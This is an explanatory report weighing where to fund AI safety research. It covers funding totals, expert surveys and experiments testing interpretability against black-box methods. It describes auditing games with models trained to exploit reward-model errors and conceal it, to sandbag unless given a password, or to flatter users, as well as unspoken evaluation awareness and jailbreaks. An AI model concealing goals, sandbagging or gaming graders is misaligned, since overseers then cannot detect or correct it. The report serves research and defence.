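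The total for evaluations, by contrast, overstates the money spent on them. About $66 million of it is funding for government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union, which do more than evaluate models. Canada's $36.5 million covers five years and Australia's $19.7 million covers four, or about $7 million and $5 million a year.

The 37-fold gap is harder to believe than the history's broader finding that money and publications often arrive years apart. Governance grants grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and government funding for safety became substantial only around 2023. A funder therefore shouldn't estimate an area's budget from its number of papers, or assume that an area with few grants is short of money.

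### Why the totals are unreliable

Double counting is the easiest error to make. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to the research non-profit FAR.AI from five main supporters, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Adding the $30 million to those funders' totals would count it twice. Some of it might be counted three times, since Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found CSET in 2019. FAR.AI plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, but the money will also pay for a governance team, fellowships and workshops.

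A single funder can also have more than one correct total, depending on the counting method. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts Open Philanthropy's total at $176.8 million when it adds up individual grants and about $304.5 million when it adds up annual totals. A comparison of funders would be wrong if it used one method for Open Philanthropy and the other for everyone else.

Changes in a team's work are harder to count when its name stays the same. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand models completely. Over the past year it has moved towards work that should help within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of incidents. Anyone counting by team name would still put the whole team under interpretability,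 although much of its work is now on unexpected behaviour.

A safety method's success can also distort the figures. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety topic and is now standard practice. Preprints on it rose 71-fold, from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, but safety research on the topic certainly didn't grow that much.

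Undisclosed company spending is probably the largest gap in the count, especially for interpretability. The leading developers don't publish safety budgets broken down by research area. Multiplying the number of visible researchers by a typical salary gives too low an estimate, because companies also pay in equity and supply a lot of computing power. Resolution says that it pays well above non-profit norms and still won't match the leading companies' equity. Companies would do some of this work whatever philanthropists did, which affects the value of a grant as well as the count.

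The last problem is how to count promised resources, which may never arrive. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pledged about $160 million at its launch in 2022. It had given out only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants when the exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return money. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power over four years, then disbanded the team the following May. A count of current resources should leave out promised resources until somebody can use them, while a forecast for next year should include them, weighted by the probability that they arrive.

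### Money that may come from AI wealth

The largest expected sums have not yet arrived. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if the owners gave away 10% of this each year, they would give roughly $40 billion annually. Fortune (2026) reports a similar estimate of about $300 billion flowing into philanthropy over several years. For comparison, charitable giving in the United States totalled $617.2 billion in 2025.

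These totals cover every cause, from global health to farm animals, and nobody knows what share AI safety will get. If it got 1% of $37 billion a year (an invented share), that would be $370 million, nearly as much as Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. The $37 billion assumes that donors give away 10% of their assets each year, which is doubtful. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* expects the new donors to behave much like earlier ones, with payout rates closer to the minimum than the maximum. At 5%, the legal minimum for private foundations in the United States, the same assets would provide $18.5 billion a year.

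Funding has already begun to grow. Coefficient's AI safety grants may reach about $1 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and may give around $250 million in 2026. Both 2026 figures are rough estimates.

All this makes safety funding more dependent on the companies that safety researchers study. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That description fits the expected money better than the money already spent, since most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from the fortune that Dustin Moskovitz, its main donor with his wife Cari Tuna, made at Facebook. But if donors' wealth comes increasingly from AI shares, a fall in AI share prices could cut the budgets of many safety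 organisations at once, even if they have different funders.

Organisations may also struggle to use the money if it does come. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that it will arrive faster than they can currently absorb it. They would have more to spend on hiring the same few hundred researchers, and salaries might rise faster than output. A funder should therefore rank the areas using today's totals and again using next year's likely ones. If funding grew by the same proportion in every area, an extra dollar would achieve less in all of them, but the ranking would stay the same. It would change only if funding grew faster in some areas than in others, as it might if donors from AI companies prefer the kinds of research they already know.

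## Ask experts, and read their rankings with care

A count of money and researchers shows how crowded an area is, but not how much risk work there could remove or how much progress another grant would buy. Those are matters of judgement, so funders often ask researchers. The most direct attempt is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It asked specialists what an extra $10 million, the sum our funder has to spend, would achieve in each part of the field.

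### The 2025 survey

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 20 categories and 105 sub-areas. They invited 515 researchers, mostly authors of papers they had chosen as examples of the sub-areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise, then rated the sub-areas in them from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") on two statements:

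- **Importance:** solving the sub-area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra, targeted investment over two years would bring significant, measurable progress on those challenges.

The survey's "promise" score is the product of the two average scores, with a maximum of 25. These results are the most directly relevant to the three areas. Some of the placements are debatable, especially for hidden capabilities, which include sandbagging.

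| Sub-area | Filed under | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling | Emergent capabilities | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | Unexpected behaviour | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | Unexpected behaviour | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
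| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | Unexpected behaviour | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | Interpretability | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Mechanistic understanding of reasoning | Interpretability | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (what a model knows but doesn't reveal) | Interpretability | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
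| Feature and circuit analysis | Interpretability | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

On a face-value reading of the ranking, the funder should pay for capability forecasting, which came first among all the sub-areas. Open Philanthropy's $40 million request for proposals had no topic devoted to it, but O'Brien and colleagues mention a separate Open Philanthropy request, on capability evaluations, that welcomed research on predicting emergence.

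The scores for interpretability vary too much to support one verdict on the whole area. Validating its methods was among the five sub-areas with the strongest agreement between raters. Feature and circuit analysis, which is close to the core of mechanistic interpretability, had the second-highest disagreement. Its importance scores averaged 3.43, but they had a variance of 2.95 among seven raters, which is possible only if at least one rater strongly agreed with the statement and at least one strongly disagreed.

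The tractability statement also differs from tractability in the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. It is about progress from a fixed number of extra dollars, so the ratings already reflect neglectedness, at least if respondents knew roughly how much money their field had. A funder who multiplied promise by neglectedness would count neglectedness twice.

### How firm the ranking is

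Only three people rated the importance of emergence, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had answered "neutral", its promise score would have fallen to 19.1 and its rank from first to joint fourth. Mechanistic understanding of reasoning also got a perfect score for importance from three raters. It was in the same survey category as emergence, so both scores may come from the same three people.

Small groups of raters produce extreme averages by chance, and this seems to have happened in the table. Four of the top five sub-areas had only three or four raters, as did all of the bottom four. The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about five for each sub-area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 sub-areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, but an average of three ratings is not much more reliable.

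A standard remedy is to pull every average towards a typical score, with more pull where there are fewer raters. Suppose that five imaginary raters each gave every sub-area 3.8. If $n$ real raters gave an average of $\bar{x}$, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{n\bar{x}+5\times 3.8}{n+5}$$

For emergence, importance falls from 5.00 to 4.25 and tractability from 4.25 to 4.00, so promise falls to 17.0. Latent capabilities had sixteen raters, and its promise falls only to 17.6, which puts it ahead of emergence. Both the 3.8 and the five are assumptions, so it helps to test other values.

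| Assumed score and number of imaginary raters | Emergence | Latent capabilities | Oversight of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 21.3 | 18.6 | 19.7 |
| 3.8, two raters | 18.5 | 18.1 | 18.7 |
| 3.8, five raters | 17.0 | 17.6 | 17.7 |
| 3.8, ten raters | 16.0 | 16.9 | 16.8 |
| 4.0, five raters | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 3.82 for importance and 3.53 for tractability, five raters | 16.4 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

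The last row is the easiest to defend because it uses the survey's own averages across the 76 sub-areas it ranked. With an assumed score of 3.8, latent capabilities overtakes emergence at just under three imaginary raters, and oversight of agents overtakes it at two. Emergence keeps a clear lead only if the funder thinks that three or four opinions need almost no correction. Forecasting may still be a good investment, since 17.0 is a high score, but the adjustment shows that the survey gives no good reason to put it first.

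The funder's choice between interpretability and monitoring is no clearer. Oversight of agents scored 0.29 points higher than validation of interpretability methods on importance and 0.22 points higher on tractability. Based on the published variances, the standard errors of those differences are about 0.35 and 0.31. Gaps that small would often appear by chance even if specialists as a whole rated the two equally.

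The published list of the fifteen most promising sub-areas also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues say they included only sub-areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but safety in multi-agent interactions averaged 3.86 on tractability, and mechanistic understanding of reasoning averaged 3.50. The latter also appears in the report's list of important areas where progress is difficult. Applying the rule correctly still gives fifteen sub-areas, but replaces those two with communication between agents and pluralistic value alignment (designing AI for people with different values). A funder who read only the published list would therefore get a more favourable view of interpretability than the corrected list would give.

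The summary needs checking against the scores too. IAPS's *Expert Survey*, the institute's web page about the results, advises funders with less than $10 million to support "scalable oversight tools", among other things. In the survey's classification, scalable oversight means techniques for supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check. The highest-scoring of these, in which models debate each other before a human judge, came 32nd. IAPS may have meant the monitoring of agents, which scored well.

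#### Experts rating their own fields

People who work on a problem know most about what $10 million would buy, but they also have reasons to think the problem matters. The ranking would still hold if every field overrated itself by the same amount, but not if some fields were more self-critical than others. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this because the responses were anonymous. Some respondents were willing to be harsh, as the three who rated research on optimisation and loss landscapes, a branch of deep learning theory, gave it an average of 2.00 for importance.

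The sample was also narrow. Of the 43 respondents who gave their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, and only one worked primarily for a government. The group was well placed to judge whether a method could work, but probably knew less about whether a ministry would act on a forecast, which is the weakest step in the theory of impact for capability prediction.

#### What the questions leave out

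Agreement with a statement doesn't measure the size of an effect. One respondent might think that solving a problem would cut the risk of severe harm by a tenth, another by half, and both could "strongly agree" that the reduction was significant. Promise therefore doesn't measure risk reduction per dollar, and a score of 20 doesn't mean an area is twice as good as one that scores 10. The threshold for severe harm also matters, because a funder mainly worried about human extinction may rank the areas differently from one worried about any accident that kills more than 100 people.

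The two-year limit counts against slow work. Mechanistic understanding of reasoning received the highest possible importance score, and ranked lower only because its raters doubted that $10 million could achieve much in two years. Eliciting latent knowledge had the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that such areas need larger programmes lasting several years. The low tractability scores are still relevant to a funder with exactly $10 million, unless the grant could start work that others would continue. A government that could commit $100 million for a decade should give those scores much less weight.

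Finally, the survey is old by AI standards. It closed in March 2025, and its authors say reasoning models had already raised new problems by publication. Respondents also thought 16 research directions were missing, which is another reason not to treat the list as complete.

### Other experts, other questions

Interpretability did much better in an earlier set of interviews. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by FAR.AI, summarises conversations with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, the experts named mechanistic interpretability most often, with six votes for it and two against. Black-box evaluations got four. Actual support may have been higher, because not every topic came up in every interview.

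Experts' reasons are more useful than their votes. Evan Hubinger considered deception the main danger, and argued that only mechanistic interpretability could rule it out, because nobody knew how changes to training affected the chance of producing a deceptive model. Ajeya Cotra thought that black-box evaluations might achieve 85% of what was needed, while interpretability had made no real progress and might not have enough time. The choice between them depends on whether safety requires near-certainty that a model isn't deceptive. If it does, 85% is not enough and interpretability is worth funding even though it is unlikely to succeed, but if a good chance of catching deception would prevent most of the harm, black-box evaluations are the better choice because they are cheaper.

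The two studies differ too much to show that experts in general lost enthusiasm for interpretability between 2023 and 2025. Some did, including Neel Nanda, who called it "big if true" in his interview and later moved towards more modest goals. The FAR.AI question had no budget or deadline, which favours ambitious research, whereas IAPS specified $10 million and two years. The studies also asked different people, and none of the interviewees came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation that several of them criticised.

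More recent documents draw on more people but give less guidance on what to fund first. The original Singapore Consensus, from a conference in April 2025, grouped research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, adds society's resilience to AI failures and misuse. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The writers circulated a draft, revised it over several rounds and kept the points of broad agreement. This is a good way to find priorities that hardly anyone objects to, but it produces a long list. According to the document, contributors disagree about how to prioritise the items on it.

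It still contains some evidence about the three areas. The contributors want evaluations that work even when a model can tell that it is being tested, which is more urgent now than it would have been in 2025. They think that forecasting AI's effects on society, which includes predicting progress in capabilities, gets far too little attention. They are noticeably less enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability, and say it is unclear how much unique, practical value the techniques offer. People writing a document that needs wide agreement would normally leave out a remark like that, so the doubt is probably common.

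Two other projects from 2026 address related questions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, followed by a workshop to score priorities for AI security. It ranks the priorities separately by importance and cost-effectiveness, and the two rankings differ greatly, which a single combined score would have hidden. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI ranked first for importance but outside the top six for cost-effectiveness, while an online hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The paper is also unusually open about conflicts of interest. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and standards for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. This doesn't make the ranking wrong,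 but a funder should look for support from people without a financial interest in it.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists dangerous capabilities among the five risks with the most severe expected harm. The experts estimated the chance and severity of harm, not what research could do about it, so this ranking doesn't show that capability forecasting should be a priority.

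Evaluations and dangerous capabilities keep coming up in these results, which may give a funder some comfort, but less than if the studies were independent. Casper also co-wrote the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, and O'Brien and colleagues thank him for feedback on their survey. Views also spread through the wider community. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment, and that they were impressively accurate at predicting how their peers would rate different research directions. If researchers know the received opinion this well, some of their answers may simply repeat it, and ten such answers provide less evidence than ten reached separately.

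### How to ask better questions

Surveys are best for finding out what specialists have learned from doing the work, such as which experiments are ready to run, what they would cost and where progress has stalled. They can also reveal disagreements that deserve a closer look, like the one over feature and circuit analysis. They are a poor way to find out whether a probe works better than prompting the model, because an experiment can test that directly. Researchers also can't say much about whether a company would adopt their method.

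A better survey would cover fewer topics. If the same 546 assessments had been spread over 15 sub-areas instead of 105, each sub-area would have had about 36 raters. With a variance of 1, the standard error of an average would be about 0.17, compared with 0.58 for three raters. Organisers could also assign some topics at random, so that people rated work both inside and outside their own field. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show how much specialists favour their own subject. O'Brien and colleagues suggest recording each respondent's expertise and perhaps paying people to take part.

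The questions should ask for quantities. Saeri and colleagues had experts give a probability for each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming business as usual and once assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards. The difference between the two answers is an estimate of how much the safeguards would help. Someone comparing research grants could use the same design. For example, with invented figures:

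> Monitoring of AI agents will have received about $40 million by the end of this year. What is the probability that, by December 2028, a monitor will catch 90% of deliberate sabotage in a realistic test, with false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless tasks? What would the probability be if the field received another $10 million?

The difference between the answers is the added chance of success, the input the funder found hardest to estimate. Every respondent also learns from the question how much money the field already has. Asking the question again with $50 million and a five-year deadline would show whether interpretability does badly because it is unpromising or only because it is slow.

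The Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used, adds rounds in which experts see the group's answers and reasons before revising their own. These rounds are useful when experts disagree because they know different facts. They can also push experts towards the majority, so organisers should publish the first-round answers alongside the final ones.

Questions with dates and thresholds also make it possible to check the answers later and give more weight to the people who were right. The two-year period in the 2025 survey ends between December 2026 and March 2027, but the answers will be hard to check because the tractability statement didn't specify what would count as "significant, measurable" progress. Two funders could look at the same results in monitoring or interpretability and disagree about whether the experts had been right.

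## Test whether interpretability adds anything to simpler methods

In surveys, experts disagreed about interpretability, and experiments can settle part of that disagreement. A funder should ask whether any method that uses a model's internals finds or fixes something that prompting the model, reading its chain of thought or training a simple probe could not at equal cost. This comparison tests step 3 in the theory of impact for interpretability, one of the two steps that *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* disputed.

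A probe uses internals too, so researchers need to test both whether reading internals beats looking only at outputs and whether an elaborate way of reading them beats a simple one. If an SAE beats prompting but loses to a probe, the funder has a reason to pay for probes but not for SAEs.

### How the methods work

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of activations, $h$. Probes, SAEs, steering and natural language autoencoders all start from these lists.

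A probe for harmful requests computes a score, $w\cdot h+b$, from the activations $h$ at a chosen layer. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the score is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. They can then compute the score at every token and take the highest, which requires only one weighted sum per token.

In an SAE, an encoder turns the activations into feature strengths $z$, and a decoder turns those strengths back into activations:

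$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be completely inactive. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to minimise the SAE objective, $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$. The penalty on $z$ keeps most features inactive, but training can also reduce the penalty by making the active features weaker than they should be. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the design to reduce such biases.

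Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. Researchers record activations for contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction $v$. They then replace the activation $h$ with $h+\alpha v$ while the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model answers more honestly, the direction probably plays some part in causing honest answers, which a successful probe can't establish. If $\alpha$ is too large, the output becomes incoherent.

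A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. A verbaliser takes an activation and writes a description $t$, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average error:

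$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\|h-\mathrm{reconstructor}(t)\|^2,\qquad t\sim\mathrm{verbaliser}(h)$$

If the reconstructor can rebuild $h$ from a description, the description must contain much of the information in $h$. Training has three stages:

1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would need to be thinking about at the end of each.
2. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
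3. The two train together. The reconstructor learns from its errors, while reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor can use.

NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after stage 2, and the finished ones scored 0.6 to 0.8. On this scale, 0 is the score for always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs without stage 2, the verbaliser produced garbled text while its reconstruction score kept rising. The finished NLAs usually got the general theme of a text right but made false claims about it at a substantial rate. For example, an NLA reading a passage about Korean history might name a historical source that the passage never mentioned. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) warns that users still judge NLAs mainly by reconstruction.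 But in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that as training continued, reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, stage 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each activation then needs a description of about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Models can share some of the training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that an NLA still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model, although reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model tested.

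### Looking for a known fault

SAEs did badly in a 2025 test by researchers who had good reason to want them to succeed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, tried to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 from different datasets. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's safety training, and the jailbreaks in the test set did not appear in the training data. The test set also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to copy out a dangerous question in capital letters.

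The team had expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. But ordinary probes on the activations were almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A classifier using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features it could, but it did clearly worse than the probes on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ also did worse than probes trained on $h$, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about the user's purpose.

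SAEs did help in one way, by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as endings in brackets, that a classifier could have exploited. The team removed these differences, which may have improved the ordinary probes too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar success at finding bad data with simple methods, and no consistent improvement from adding SAEs to a combination of simpler classifiers.

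A comment under *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* points out that these results matter much less to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering features. Training a probe requires knowing what to look for, and an auditor often doesn't know.

### Looking for an unknown fault

Auditing games test whether a method can find a fault that nobody has described to the auditor. One team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another team investigates. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model had a hidden motive to get high scores from its reward model, the automatic grader used in training, by exploiting the grader's mistakes. Its trainers first showed it documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 such mistakes, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, then taught it to exploit 47 of these mistakes and conceal that it was doing so.

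*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the motive. Their tools included SAEs, but this is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in the earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data. When AI agents later repeated the audit, they succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented study, and failed with one trained without it. The SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, which an auditor who has the documents can do directly.

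NLAs did better when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and varied its tools. With an NLA, the auditor could find the motive without access to the training data. A typical successful auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA output that described this as a known bias of reward models. NLAs also raised the success rate when the auditor had the full training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition.

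This is the best evidence so far that reading internals can replace something an outside auditor may not have, but there are three reasons for caution. The NLA worked at a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located the relevant feature, but one trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. And when the auditor could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, search alone did well and the NLA added nothing.

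AuditBench provides a broader comparison, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if one was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

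The best tools were black-box. One had the model continue a document from its opening, without chat formatting. This worked no better than chat when the investigator used it alone, but success rose to 58.0% when a helper model wrote many varied openings. Two other prompting methods improved to 53.2% and 51.6% with the same kind of help.

The value of white-box tools depended on how the models had learned their behaviours. Some had learned from documents describing the behaviour and others from example conversations. All were then trained not to confess, some more strongly than others.

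| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone | Document completion with a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points better | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Weaker | About the same | Modest improvement |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better |

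The white-box column averages five tools, which hides some successes. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and adding an SAE raised this to 8, though two of the helper-assisted prompting tools reached 15. Steering models towards honesty cut the overall success rate across the benchmark to 22.3%, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

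Sheshadri and colleagues limited how much the investigator could write but did not count the tools' output towards that limit, so the tools weren't compared on equal resources. They also added each tool to ordinary chat rather than to the best black-box tool, so the benchmark doesn't measure what a funder would want to know, which is how much an SAE adds for an auditor who already has document completion with a helper. Still, the results show that a developer without good automated prompting should probably buy that first.

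### When the model imitates a weaker one

Prompting works less well when a model gives convincing bad answers. Researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested this in a game about sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities. One, Cedar, imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks unless its prompt began with a secret password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had its usual formatting.

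Two of the three innocent models had odd habits that the red team had added to cause false alarms. One switched languages while reasoning, and the other used too many double negatives.

A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, prompting the models and using probes for deception. It had the models' weights but could not yet train the models further. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger.

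In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagger's full ability on that task. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team's estimate of the chance that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. But some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, and the team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking tasks. The team finished with two of five correct.

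Probes gave better evidence than the transcripts. They detected deception in one of the sandbaggers across many tasks, and the blue team would have made somewhat better predictions if it had relied on them. It did not rely on them because they also reacted to double negatives, and nobody could tell how much to trust their scores. A grant could address this problem by paying for tests of probes on harmless but unusual models.

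The most effective method in the game required access to the weights but no interpretation of them, so a funder shouldn't count its success as a success for interpretability. The game also doesn't show that training would work as well against a model that hid its abilities without having been deliberately trained to, since password-protected behaviour may be unusually easy to undo. The final game had one blue team and five models, which is too few to estimate detection rates.

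### Planted faults may be too easy to find

The positive results for interpretability mostly come from models with planted behaviours. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to find in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven methods to train 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military discussions. Within each group, they matched how often the models displayed the quirk, so that a quirk would not be easier to find just because it was stronger.

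One of their tools was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had picked up the quirk by imitating another model's outputs. Quirks were also usually hard to find when the researchers had mixed them into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise. The strongest results generally came from comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which an auditor may not have. The models had about a billion parameters and the quirks were trivial, so the exact percentages won't carry over to leading models, but they are still a good reason to discount a success rate from a single training method.

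In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behaviour in real conversations, instead of planting faults, and ran experiments to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B said that a piece of code produced numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names had evidently caused the mistake.

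Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. It either read only the conversation or could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, no tool improved its accuracy. The researchers also varied how many times it could use a tool and how much each use returned. Across these settings, adding a tool changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval for the change included zero. The overall result was the same for two other predictor models and for a second model under study.

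The tools often described the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. Among predictions where the change mattered, only 0.6% came with an NLA description that explicitly described the causal link. Running the experiments cost only about $1 to $2 per behaviour in fees for the investigating model and gave a much more reliable answer.

Defenders of NLAs can reply that the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which other methods can then check. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, an early version sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. Researchers then suspected that some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated answers, and they found such examples in the data.

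However, when Karvonen and colleagues described that behaviour to two older Claude models, without any data from internals, the models guessed the cause within three attempts in at least 6 of 10 trials. They did at least as well on three other cases from the NLA research. If a chatbot can produce the right hypothesis cheaply, the value of an expensive tool lies in helping researchers identify which hypothesis is true, and the prediction experiment found no such benefit.

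Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, about the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It usually answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, which suggests that its activations contained knowledge it couldn't report. But the more capable Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. Asking a better model is therefore a strong alternative to an NLA for a small model, but the developer of the most capable model in the world has no better model to ask.

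### Where outputs stop being informative

Even if all these methods find no fault in a model, a funder can't conclude that it is safe. An SAE can discard the relevant information, and an NLA can be reading the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some of its internal information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Because all of these methods could miss the same fault, a clean result from every one would not justify removing other safeguards.

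The best reply is that clean results from black-box tests have the same weakness, which grows as models get better at controlling what they reveal. Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of a weaker model because it had learned to copy one. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Examining a model's internals is most useful in such cases, where reading more output would not help.

Evaluation awareness is the clearest current example. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for unspoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later examined it in Claude Opus 4.6. They generated NLA descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and marked the response as aware if any description mentioned a test. They marked more than 5% of responses as aware on 10 of 16 sets of test questions, and on seven of those ten sets the model never mentioned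 being tested. The rate was 4% in transcripts of real coding work, and both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing tests.

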